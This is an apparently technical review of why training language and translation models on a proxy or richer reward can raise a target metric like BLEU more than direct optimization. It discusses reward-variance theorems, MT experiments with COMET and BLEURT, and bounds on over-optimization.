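The second theorem shows that, for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by $\gamma$. Another reward, which orders at most a fraction $2/n$ of the pairs correctly when there are $n$ possible outputs, achieves the same increase in a time of order $1/p_{\theta_0}(y)$, where $y$ is some sufficiently good output. With a thousand possible outputs, that is an accuracy of at most 0.2%. The slow reward keeps the true order but gives all the likely outputs nearly the same score. The fast reward scores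 one good output far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order.

Both rewards are deliberately extreme examples. The theorem proves that such rewards exist, but not that accurate rewards tend to be slow. A more general version proves that both slow and fast rewards exist at almost any level of accuracy. A third result shows that the better reward depends on the starting model, because a reward that singles out one output gives almost no gradient to a model that almost never produces it.

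These results concern gradient-based training. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal if, instead of training the model, engineers sample several outputs and keep the one with the highest reward.

### A proxy that beat the true reward

The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the true reward in place of human judges. Razin and colleagues trained five proxies on pairs of answers ranked by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in how many pairs came from Pythia and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the answers to any prompt.

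| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half the pairs from the model | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no pairs from the model | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

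They then ran policy gradient on 8,284 prompts for six epochs, with three runs per reward. Two epochs made one full pass over the prompts. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The flattened reward was perfectly accurate but did clearly worse than less accurate proxies. With longer training, the proxies' advantage disappeared. The true reward levelled off sooner under them, and in some cases it fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is over-optimization.

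The reversal occurs here under unusually clean conditions. The proxies were trained only on the true reward's own rankings, and even the best of them misranked a third of the pairs the model produced, so a better measure of quality cannot explain their early lead. Better generalization cannot explain it either, because Razin and colleagues measured the gains on the training prompts and found nearly identical results on test prompts. In the identity set out earlier, the first bracket was positive, meaning that direct optimization was behind for a while on its own training data.

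Reward variance predicted the early gains well. Across the five proxies and the flattened reward, its correlation with the rise in the true reward after one epoch was 0.83, while the correlation for accuracy on the model's own outputs was −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. But these correlations are based on only six points, one of which the team built to be accurate but low in variance. In a repeat with a one-billion-parameter model, the correlation for variance was 0.41. In another repeat, where that model had first learned to imitate UltraFeedback answers, the correlation was only 0.26, although the proxy's early lead over the true reward was even larger. The trained proxies in that repeat all had variances between 0.69 and 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the true reward.

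A further experiment used four published reward models of up to eight billion parameters to train language models of up to about three billion. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting model, and training on it always produced the largest increase in the score being optimised. But high variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model favours, including its mistakes. With Pythia-2.8B, training on RM-Gemma-2B raised the true reward by only 0.094, while training on GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had slightly lower variance (0.518 against 0.540) and better accuracy (74% against 64%), raised it by 0.167.

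### What scaling the rewards changes

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. With exact gradients, this also makes training $c$ times as fast, but a larger learning rate would do the same. The reward is no more informative than before. Comparing the variances of different rewards is therefore meaningful only when the rewards are on the same scale.

Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance one, so the variances in the table are roughly the share of each reward's variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. That share was about 26% for the true reward. The rest came from some prompts scoring higher than others regardless of the answer, and training can't use that variation. For the proxy trained on the model's own outputs, the share was 63%. Some of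 the proxy's early advantage may therefore come from the scaling, which shrank the differences between answers to the same prompt more for the true reward than for the proxy.

The team also tested a second normalization scheme on the one-billion-parameter model, dividing each reward by its typical spread within a prompt. Variance, computed on the original scale, still correlated strongly with the rise in the training reward (0.94). Its correlation with the rise in the true reward fell to 0.28, below the 0.42 for accuracy on the model's own outputs. The link between variance and progress on the true reward therefore depends on how the rewards are normalized.

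Multiplying a flat reward by a constant did not help in the preliminary experiments. Scaling the reward amplifies the noise in sampled gradients along with the signal. The experiments also used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely cancels except where it changes the reward's balance with other terms in the objective.

### Mediocre outputs as traps

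So far a flat true reward has been the problem, and a proxy with more spread the remedy. A proxy can also help by being cruder than the truth. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort the errors in a proxy by their effect on training:

| Error in the proxy | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: the model learns to produce the bad output |
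| A bad output, likelier than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score below the model's starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| A very improbable output gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre output, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial: training avoids stalling on it |

The categories follow from how the logits move. Shang and colleagues describe each output $y$ by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and let its logit be the inner product of $\phi(y)$ with the parameters. With exact gradients and very small steps,

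$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\sum_{z}p(z)\,\bigl(r(z)-J\bigr)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

If the features of different outputs are orthogonal and have length one, only the term $z=y$ is nonzero, and the logit of $y$ rises at the rate $p(y)(r(y)-J)$, as in the tabular case. The logits of outputs that score below the average reward $J$ fall. Among outputs that score above it, the logit of a likely output with a middling reward can rise faster than that of an unlikely output with the top reward. As the model produces the middling output more often, the average reward approaches that output's reward, and the gradient approaches zero because nearly everything the model produces has about the same reward.

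Their main theorem compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that differs only in giving the mediocre output the lowest score. Let $p_*$ be the starting probability of the best output. Getting close to the best possible reward takes a time of at least order $p_*^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most order $p_*^{-1}$ with the proxy. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as $p_*$ shrinks, but very slowly, since $p_*$ has to fall by a factor of $10^{13}$ for the ratio to rise tenfold. The theorem also applies only when the mediocre output starts with a probability of more than 88%. Simulations show the stall outside that range too, for example when the best output starts at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%.

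That case also shows why starting variance alone doesn't determine how quickly a reward leads to the best output. Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, so the variance of the true reward is 0.82 at the start. Lowering the mediocre output's score to −1 cuts the starting variance to 0.19, yet this proxy leads to the best output sooner. This happens because the true reward's variance shrinks before training reaches the best output.

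Whether credit for a mediocre output helps or hurts can depend on how similar that output is to the best one. If their features point in roughly the same direction, learning the mediocre output also raises the best one. Under some conditions, the model never gets close to the best output without this credit. If the features point in opposing directions, the stall gets worse and can become permanent. A translation with one wrong word probably shares many features with the correct translation, which makes partial credit safer there than when the features are perpendicular. Shang and colleagues also used these categories to build new accuracy measures for reward models, and tested rewards for partly correct answers on real language models.

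### Three outputs

A small example shows how a proxy can both help and harm. A tabular model has three outputs with probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the expected true reward equals the probability of the best output. The proxy gives the middle output a reward of 0.5 and otherwise agrees with the true reward. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 67%.

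With exact gradients each logit moves at the rate $\dot\theta_i=p_i(r_i-J)$, and each probability at the rate $\dot p_i=p_i\bigl(\dot\theta_i-\sum_j p_j\dot\theta_j\bigr)$. Under the true reward $J=0.01$, and the three logits move at 0.0099, −0.0009 and −0.0090. The best output's probability then rises by

$$\dot p_1=0.01\times(0.0099+0.0081)=0.00018$$

per unit of time. Under the proxy $J=0.055$, the logits move at 0.0095, 0.0401 and −0.0495, and

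$$\dot p_1=0.01\times(0.0095+0.0409)=0.00050$$

which is about 2.8 times as fast. The best output's own logit rises slightly more slowly than before, because the average it has to beat is higher. The gain comes from the worst output, which loses ground more than five times as fast and gives up probability to the other two. The reward variance has tripled, from 0.0099 to 0.0295.

The middle output benefits far more. Its probability rises by 0.0073 per unit of time, over fourteen times as fast as that of the best one. Solving the equations numerically gives the following course:

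| Time | Best output, trained on true reward | Best output, trained on proxy | Middle output, trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 21% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 60% |
| 32 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 90% |
| 80 | 96% | 1.7% | 96% |

Training on the proxy gives a higher true reward until about time 26. During proxy training, the probability of the best output rises to 2.3% and then falls to 1.5% because the middle output displaces it. The proxy's variance rises to about 0.07 and then drops to about 0.01. The best output later recovers, but it reaches 50% only at about time 175, compared with time 61 when training on the true reward. An experimenter who compared the two runs at time 16 would therefore find the proxy ahead, but would find it behind at time 32.

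Switching from the proxy to the true reward partway through training works better than training on either alone. If the switch happens at time 16, the best output reaches 50% at about time 48. By the time of the switch, the worst output no longer dominates because of the proxy, and from then on the true reward doesn't reinforce the middle one.

Dividing each reward by its initial standard deviation, which puts the two on a common scale, weakens the case for the proxy. The proxy's initial advantage falls from 2.8 times to 1.6 times, and its time to reach 50% rises from nearly three times that of the true reward to nearly five times.

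The example treats the outputs as unrelated, which makes the trap more likely. In one of their simulations, Shang and colleagues instead used features of length 1 for the middle output and 1.5 for the best output, with an inner product of 1.06. With these values in the example, the best output's logit initially rises at 0.064 under the proxy and the middle one's at 0.050, so the best output gains on the middle one from the beginning.

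### From exact gradients to eight samples

Both groups of theorists assume exact gradients, which are computed over every possible output. Shang and colleagues also assume a single prompt and logits that are linear in the parameters. Razin and colleagues' first theorem covers general networks, but their comparisons between fast and slow rewards hold only for tabular policies.

In real training, each update uses only a handful of samples. If the model in the example produces eight outputs per update, the chance that none of them is the best one is $0.99^8$, or 92%. Every output in those groups gets a true reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the proxy, only 43% of groups consist entirely of the worst output, so the model gets some guidance from 57% of groups instead of 8%. But most of that 57% still lack the best output, and from those the model can only learn to prefer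 the middle output to the worst.

Some algorithms also rescale rewards within each group. GRPO, a policy gradient method widely used for language models, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group with one middle output and seven of the worst, the middle output gets a rescaled score of about 2.6, exactly what a single success among seven failures gets under the true reward. Cutting the middle output's reward from 0.5 to 0.1 would change nothing in such a group. In a group of two, rescaling preserves only which output scored higher.

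Under this kind of algorithm, the size of the reward variance matters less and the frequency of ties matters more. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with GRPO, using four published reward models. Training on the one with the lowest variance (0.405) raised the true reward the most, by 0.131, while the other three, with variances above 0.52, raised it by 0.067 to 0.101. If Wieting and colleagues had used such an algorithm, BLEU's ties would have mattered more than the average gaps in their comparison, but their minimum risk training did not rescale rewards in this way.

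*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to all-or-nothing rewards, citing the theorems on variance, and finds faster convergence and better results. The theorems cannot explain the improvement if the noise averages to zero and is drawn afresh each time, because each output's expected reward, and therefore the exact gradient, is unchanged. Any benefit must then come from the noise's effect on small groups of samples, where it breaks ties at random and so keeps updating the model even when the original rewards provide no gradient.

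## The view that the richer reward is a better measure of quality

A metric fitted to human ratings, such as COMET, can give a high score to a good translation that BLEU scores lower because of its wording. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, argue that this makes COMET a better reward, because it pushes the model toward translations that people would rate highly. This explains why training on COMET can improve BLEU more than training on BLEU itself only if better translations also share more words with the reference, an assumption they leave implicit.

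On this explanation, the advantage comes mainly from generalization, since a better translator also does better on new sentences. It does not depend on ties or reward variance. It also predicts that the metrics that agree best with human judgments make the best rewards. A comparison of eight rewards, covered in a later section, tests this directly.

### When better translations share more words with the reference

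*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a sentence with several valid translations. The German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen" reports that an outbreak was predictable. One translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'" and another wrote "The outbreak happened 'on cue'". A translation model translated the idiom word for word, as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'".

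Suppose the only reference is the "predictably" version. Leaving punctuation aside, the "on cue" version and the mistranslation each have five words and share only "the outbreak" with the reference, so both get a smoothed BLEU of 0.34. A model that learned to write "on cue" instead of the mistranslation would translate better, but its BLEU score would not change.

The inference can still hold over many sentences. If either translator's version is equally likely to be the reference, "on cue" scores 1 in half of cases and 0.34 in the rest, averaging 0.67, while the mistranslation always scores 0.34. The correct translation's advantage shrinks as the number of valid wordings grows. With ten equally likely wordings that share only "the outbreak", it would average about 0.41.

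More generally, let $q$ be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, $a$ the average overlap of the correct outputs with the reference, and $b$ that of the flawed ones. The model's average overlap is then $qa+(1-q)b$. If training changes the three values to $q'$, $a'$ and $b'$, the average changes by

$$\underbrace{(q'-q)(a'-b')}_{\text{fewer errors}}+\underbrace{q\,(a'-a)}_{\text{wording of correct outputs}}+\underbrace{(1-q)(b'-b)}_{\text{wording of flawed outputs}}$$

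The view relies on the gain from fewer errors. That gain is large when errors result in far fewer matching words, as when a model omits a town or repeats a phrase. It is small for a mistake like "with announcement", and a reward that gives higher scores to correct but unusual wordings can cancel the gain by lowering $a$.

For strong systems, a higher BLEU score can even accompany a worse translation. Freitag and colleagues scored a second human translation of an English-German test set against the first and got a BLEU of 31.5, while their model's output got 34.3. Professional translators gave the human translation an error score of 0.39 and the model's 2.03.

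### Training on COMET and COMET-QE

Ramos and colleagues started from T5-Large, a general-purpose text model, and fine-tuned it for translation with the likelihood loss. They then trained it with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The rewards were BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE, a variant of COMET that does not need a reference translation.

Because random sampling gave worse candidates, the model produced its outputs during training by beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial translations at each step. The policy gradient formula assumes random samples, so beam search makes the updates approximate. It also gives the model fewer alternatives to learn from.

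The training data came from two large, noisy collections, with 4.5 million English-German and over 40 million English-French sentence pairs. Ramos and colleagues scored the pairs with COMET-QE and kept the best 500,000 and 300,000 respectively, having tried several sizes. On this filtered data the BLEU scores were:

| Training | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 35.45 | 35.62 |
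| Then PPO on BLEU | 35.55 | 36.26 |
| Then PPO on COMET | 35.90 | 36.62 |
| Then PPO on COMET-QE | 35.96 | 36.25 |

They conclude that "optimizing for COMET(-QE) yields superior BLEU scores compared to direct optimization for BLEU", and suggest that this is likely because the reward signals are more effective. Training on COMET gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU for both language pairs, but training on COMET-QE did so only for German. For French, its BLEU score was 0.01 lower.

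The team repeated the comparison on other selections of data, including random subsets and subsets chosen with two cross-lingual encoders, XLM-R and MUSE. They also used the smaller IWSLT2017 collections of translated talks. The table shows how far each learned reward came out above or below the BLEU reward, in BLEU points:

| Data for fine-tuning and PPO | German, COMET | German, COMET-QE | French, COMET | French, COMET-QE |
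|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.35 | −0.49 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Random subset | +0.47 | +0.39 | +1.40 | −0.65 |
| XLM-R subset | +0.39 | +0.36 | −0.70 | −1.11 |
| MUSE subset | −0.16 | −0.31 | +0.45 | +0.07 |
| Everything, then COMET-QE subset for PPO | +0.21 | +0.11 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| COMET-QE subset | +0.35 | +0.41 | +0.36 | −0.01 |
| IWSLT2017 talks | −0.31 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Training on COMET beats training on BLEU in 10 of 14 comparisons, by 0.22 points on average. Training on COMET-QE beats training on BLEU in 8 of 14, but averages 0.07 points lower. On the unfiltered German data, training on COMET-QE gave 34.21 and training on BLEU gave 34.70, both below the model's 35.04 before PPO.

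The reversal almost disappears on the talks, where BLEU training worked best. BLEU training added 1.73 points in German and 3.11 in French on the talks, compared with 0.10 and 0.64 on the filtered data.

Ramos and colleagues report neither significance tests nor repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of a 0.35-point gap comes from the random seed. The differences in the table range from −1.11 to +1.40 with no clear pattern, which is another reason for caution. Gaps this small are also weak evidence of a difference in quality. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), when two systems differ by 1.06 BLEU, the BLEU ranking matches the human ranking only about 65% of the time.

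The study has no human ratings of the PPO models, and its other metrics don't show the better translations that the view requires. On the filtered German data, the model trained on BLEU had the highest scores on COMET (86.8, against 86.7 for the models trained on COMET and COMET-QE) and COMET-QE (45.0, against 44.1 for COMET training and 44.7 for COMET-QE training). It also scored highest on BLEURT, which was not used as a reward. The view that COMET training wins by producing better translations cannot explain why BLEU training led on these richer metrics. In French, COMET-QE training led on all three learned metrics, but its BLEURT score of 68.1 only equalled that of the model before PPO.

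The German result is even more surprising because learned metrics usually give higher scores to systems tuned on a related metric. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. This interference weakens the evidence in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), where training on xCOMET gave a higher COMET score than training on BLEU.

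### Filtering moved BLEU more than the reward did

In French, fine-tuning on the COMET-QE subset instead of the full collection raised BLEU from 31.49 to 35.62 before PPO began. The choice among the three rewards then made a difference of at most 0.37. A random subset gave 31.27, so the improvement came from which pairs the filter kept, not from using fewer pairs. MUSE gave 35.49, so most of the benefit did not require a metric trained on human ratings.

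PPO on the unfiltered French data raised BLEU by about the same amount, to between 35.47 and 35.50, and the choice of reward again made little difference. The starting model was apparently so far below what the network could achieve that training on any of the three rewards improved it.

Pombal and colleagues found a similar effect of filtering without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for English-Chinese translation on 80,000 pairs from a pool of ten million. The model scored 21.70 BLEU when the pairs were chosen at random and 26.16 when they were the ones COMETKiwi rated highest. A team that uses a learned metric both to filter its data and as the reward in training could easily credit the reward with gains that came from the filtering.

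Ramos and colleagues used the same filtered data for every reward in their main comparison, so filtering alone cannot explain the gap between rewards. It might still favour the COMET-QE reward, because the filter kept the references that COMET-QE scored highest, and a model trained to score well on COMET-QE may write in the style of those references. But the test references were not filtered, and in French, combining the filter with the COMET-QE reward gave no advantage over BLEU.

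The unfiltered data is a better test of the quality view. A wrong or badly aligned reference corrupts the BLEU reward and, to some extent, the COMET reward, but not COMET-QE, which doesn't use references. If the quality view is right, COMET-QE should therefore have its largest advantage on noisy data. Instead, it did worst of the three in German and tied with COMET in French. On the random subsets, COMET-QE did better on some and BLEU on others. Noise in the source sentences could be one reason, since COMET-QE does use those.

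### Raising overlap without seeing the reference

COMET-QE is the most informative reward for testing this view because it doesn't use a reference. COMET does, so it can work as a softer version of BLEU that rewards closeness to the reference and is easier to learn from. COMET-QE can't pull the model toward one translator's wording. If training on it still raises overlap with references, the model must have learned something that good references have in common, and accurate translation is the obvious candidate.

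Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, show that training on a richer reward can raise a simpler metric. They used GRPO to train NLLB-200, an open model that translates between 200 languages, on English sentences alone. Half of the reward came from COMETKiwi and half from LaBSE, which measures how close the source and the translation are in a shared embedding space. Scores on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, rose for all 13 target languages in the main experiment. For Basque, the score rose more than it did after three passes of supervised training on human translations.

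The largest gain was 5.03 points, for Traditional Chinese, which the model had been confusing with Simplified Chinese. Blinded annotators compared the tuned and untuned versions of the smaller model, and preferred the tuned one for 68% of Traditional Chinese sentences and the untuned one for 8%. They had no significant preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where the chrF++ gains were below two points. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did not train a model on chrF++, so they show that a reference-free reward can improve an overlap score, but not that it improves the score more than training on it directly.

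Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, did make that comparison, using GRPO on Qwen2.5 language models with three and seven billion parameters. Their rewards were BLEU, COMETKiwi and the sum of the two. The BLEU scores were:

| Direction and model size | Before | BLEU reward | COMETKiwi reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, 3B | 14.26 | 21.53 | 18.41 | 22.54 |
| English-Chinese, 3B | 15.90 | 33.70 | 24.32 | 36.27 |
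| Chinese-English, 7B | 18.23 | 23.56 | 16.62 | 23.98 |
| English-Chinese, 7B | 31.14 | 40.11 | 23.07 | 40.97 |

Training on COMETKiwi alone gave BLEU scores 3 to 17 points lower than training on BLEU directly, and it left the larger model with a lower BLEU score than before training. Training on the sum of COMETKiwi and BLEU, a richer reward that includes the target metric, gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone in all four comparisons, by 0.42 to 2.57 points.

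On the quality view, COMETKiwi reduces errors and BLEU keeps the wording close to what translators usually write, which would naturally explain the result. However, adding a continuous score also separates candidates that tie on BLEU, so the result fits equally well with the view that richer rewards are easier to learn from.

### Choosing among candidates with the same metrics

A learned metric can also improve translations without any training. In reranking, the model generates $N$ candidates for a source sentence $x$, and a reference-free metric $Q$ picks the best. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a reference-based metric $u$ and lets the candidates serve as references for one another:

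$$\hat y_{\text{rerank}}=\arg\max_{y}\,Q(x,y),\qquad \hat y_{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{y}\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y_j,y)$$

Both methods help to isolate the quality view, because without gradients it makes no difference how easy a reward is to learn from. If the metric's judgment alone raised BLEU, it should do so here too. Ramos and colleagues tried both on the models they had fine-tuned on filtered data, with 100 candidates per sentence:

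| Method | German COMET-QE | German BLEU | French COMET-QE | French BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of a learned metric after filtering | 42.0 | 35.45 | 13.5 | 35.62 |
| PPO on COMET-QE | 44.7 | 35.96 | 17.7 | 36.25 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with COMET | 47.9 | 33.58 | 27.0 | 34.89 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 53.8 | 31.46 | 39.1 | 29.99 |

They conclude that training generalizes across metrics, while reranking may overfit the metric it uses. The table could also be explained more simply by how far each method raised COMET-QE. PPO changed it only slightly, while the methods that raised it more lowered BLEU, and larger increases came with larger drops. The MT-R1-Zero results support this explanation, because training raised COMETKiwi strongly, from 63.4 to 72.1 for the larger English-Chinese model, and BLEU fell by eight points.

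BLEU can fall even as translations improve. When Freitag and colleagues used a version of BLEURT for minimum Bayes risk decoding from English to German, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4, but the error score that translators gave the output improved from 2.03 to 1.66. The chosen translations were far less probable under the model than its usual output. They had fewer errors, but their wording was rarer and matched the reference less often.

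Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, reranked up to 1,024 candidates with COMETKiwi. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the average human rating of 50 English-Japanese segments rose from 44.7 to 67.4. The same model's English-Chinese BLEU rose from 35.2 to 35.4. In Icelandic, BLEU dropped for all but the largest model because the outputs mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese, an error that COMETKiwi did not detect.

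*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) also reports a case in which human ratings fell along with BLEU. Reranking English-Russian translations with COMET-QE raised COMET but lowered BLEU from 23.86 to 20.32 and the average human rating from 3.62 to 3.25 out of 5.

The same team got better results by combining four reference-free metrics with the model's own probability and tuning the weights to maximize COMET. For a small English-German model, this reranker raised BLEU from 29.12 to 30.16 and the human rating from 3.68 to 3.90. For a large model, it lowered BLEU from 36.01 to 34.26, while the human rating rose only from 4.28 to 4.33.

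Minimum Bayes risk decoding showed the same divide. With the small model, using COMET gave slightly higher BLEU than using BLEU (29.43 against 29.25), but with the large model it gave much lower BLEU (33.04 against 34.94). The small model was trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs, roughly as many as the models in the SIMILE experiment, and probably still made errors that reduced the number of words matching the reference.

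## The view that the result is fragile or not due to the reward

Sceptics object that the reversal depends on details of the experiment and often fails to appear. They also argue that tuning can raise BLEU even when the reward carries no information about quality, so a higher BLEU score would be weak evidence for the reward used.

### When BLEU and BLEURT disagree

Shu and colleagues tuned four models that translate into English, once on smoothed BLEU and once on BLEURT. Their results go clearly against the reversal:

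| From | BLEU, untuned | BLEU, tuned on BLEU | BLEU, tuned on BLEURT | BLEURT, untuned | BLEURT, tuned on BLEU | BLEURT, tuned on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

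Each reward gave the best result on its own metric in all four languages. Training on BLEU also raised BLEURT in three languages, but training on BLEURT raised BLEU only in Romanian, and only slightly. In Japanese, training on BLEURT lowered BLEU by eight points. It also led to far more changes to the text, an average of 12.3 tokens per sentence, compared with 4.7 in German and 4.3 in Russian.

Human judges did not clearly favor either model. Crowdworkers compared the models' outputs with the reference for up to 50 sentences each in German, Russian and Japanese. Across the three languages, they judged the BLEURT-trained model more accurate in meaning in 27% of cases and the BLEU-trained model more accurate in 23%, a difference of about six sentences. The two models tied on fluency. The largest margin in any comparison was for BLEU training in German, which improved accuracy over the untuned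 model in 29% of cases and reduced it in 7%.

The Japanese judgments are also odd because crowdworkers rated the BLEURT-trained model about as accurate as the untuned one, despite its eight-point drop in BLEU. They preferred the BLEURT-trained model in 26% of cases and the untuned model in 29%. The loss in BLEU and the gain in BLEURT therefore made little difference that readers noticed.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations where BLEURT had risen sharply but smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 of them better than the untuned model's version, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Because they picked sentences with large BLEURT gains, the share of real improvements is probably lower among the other translations.

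### Why the SIMILE and BLEURT studies disagree

Training on SIMILE raised BLEU more than training on BLEU in four languages out of four, and training on BLEURT did so in none. The two experiments differ in much more than the reward:

| | SIMILE study | BLEURT study |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss during tuning | Weight of 0.2 to 0.4 | None |
| Candidates used in each update | All eight | Best and worst of ten |
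| Rule for choosing the model compared on BLEU | Highest validation BLEU across settings | Highest validation reward |
| Training sentence pairs | 208,000 to 284,000 | 608,000 to 4.5 million |
| BLEU before tuning | 14.5 to 27.5 | 28.8 to 34.2 |

The missing likelihood loss may matter most. Shu and colleagues minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-s_\theta(y^+)+s_\theta(y^-)\bigr),\qquad m=\alpha\,\bigl(R(y^+)-R(y^-)\bigr)$$

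where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the candidates with the highest and lowest reward, $s_\theta$ is the model's own score for a candidate, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin $m$. The loss pushes the two candidates apart until the better one leads by $m$. The human reference affects training only through the reward, so when BLEURT replaces BLEU, little remains to keep the model close to the wording that translators use.

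In the SIMILE study, the models were also trained with a likelihood loss to reproduce the references, whichever reward was used, so the SIMILE reward did not have to raise BLEU by itself. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen models. Training on COMETKiwi alone gave much lower BLEU than training on BLEU, but training on both gave the highest BLEU. A richer reward may need to be combined with another training signal that keeps the wording conventional.

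The studies also chose models by different rules, which favour different outcomes. Shu and colleagues checked the validation reward every 20 updates and kept the highest-scoring model, so they chose the BLEURT-trained model at its peak in BLEURT. Its BLEU may have been higher earlier in the run. Wieting and colleagues compared BLEU scores using the SIMILE settings that did best on validation BLEU. Both rules suit their purposes, but only the second measures how much BLEU a richer reward can produce.

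The starting models also differ. The weaker models in the SIMILE study had more plain errors to fix, so better translations had more room to raise BLEU. The Romanian exception loosely fits this explanation, since that model was smaller than the other three and had the least training data. But its BLEURT score also rose the least, which would limit any drop in BLEU regardless of how strong the starting model was.

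SIMILE is also probably closer to BLEU than BLEURT is. It rewards the reference's content words and their near-synonyms, whereas BLEURT agreed only weakly with BLEU on the best candidates. Wieting and colleagues report no comparable correlation for SIMILE, so this difference is plausible but unmeasured.

The popular explanation that ties in BLEU cause the reversal looks weaker after this comparison. Wieting and colleagues blamed ties for slow learning, and Shu and colleagues saw them too. Beam search produced similar candidates, many had equal BLEU scores, and validation BLEU was less stable during training than validation BLEURT. Training on BLEU still gave the higher BLEU every time, so ties can slow direct optimization but are not enough to make it do worse than training on a richer reward.

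Nobody has yet separated these differences by running BLEURT in the SIMILE recipe and SIMILE in the BLEURT recipe. Without that experiment, the disagreement shows that the recipe can determine the result, but not which part of the recipe is responsible.

### How a learned metric stops helping

If BLEU is the goal, the Japanese result looks like over-optimization, because BLEURT kept improving while BLEU collapsed. A learned metric has flaws that training can exploit. For example, Shu and colleagues constructed two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname, and BLEURT gave them very different scores.

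A result by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, makes the danger more precise. Let $R$ be the richer reward and $M$ the target metric, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the outputs of the untuned model $p_0$, and let $r$ be their correlation there. For a tuned model $p$ that produces nothing $p_0$ could not produce,

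$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[M]\;\ge\;r\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\Vert\,p_0)-\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]^2}$$

where $\chi^2(p\,\Vert\,p_0)=\sum_y (p(y)-p_0(y))^2/p_0(y)$ measures how far tuning has moved the model.

Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and tuning raises the richer reward by half a standard deviation. The smallest movement that can achieve this has $\chi^2=0.25$. The second term is then zero, and the target metric rises by at least 0.15 standard deviations. If tuning moves the model further, to $\chi^2=0.5$, for the same gain in reward, the lower bound becomes $0.15-0.95\times0.5$, or about −0.33, so the target metric could fall by about a third of a standard deviation.

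This is a worst case, and $\chi^2$ quickly becomes huge for long texts, so the formula can't predict the BLEU of a real system. But it shows why a modest correlation on the starting model's outputs guarantees little once training has changed those outputs. It also gives a reason to expect better results from short training, or from a likelihood loss that limits how far the model moves, than from maximizing a learned metric.

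### The earlier record and the language models

Before neural translation, BLEU was hard to beat as a training metric. Wieting and colleagues recount that in 2010 Cer, Manning and Jurafsky compared several metrics for tuning statistical systems and found BLEU robust. The WMT translation workshop later ran contests in which teams submitted metrics for tuning a fixed system. Nearly all the metrics performed alike in 2011. The differences were larger in the 2015 and 2016 contests, and BLEU was a strong choice overall.

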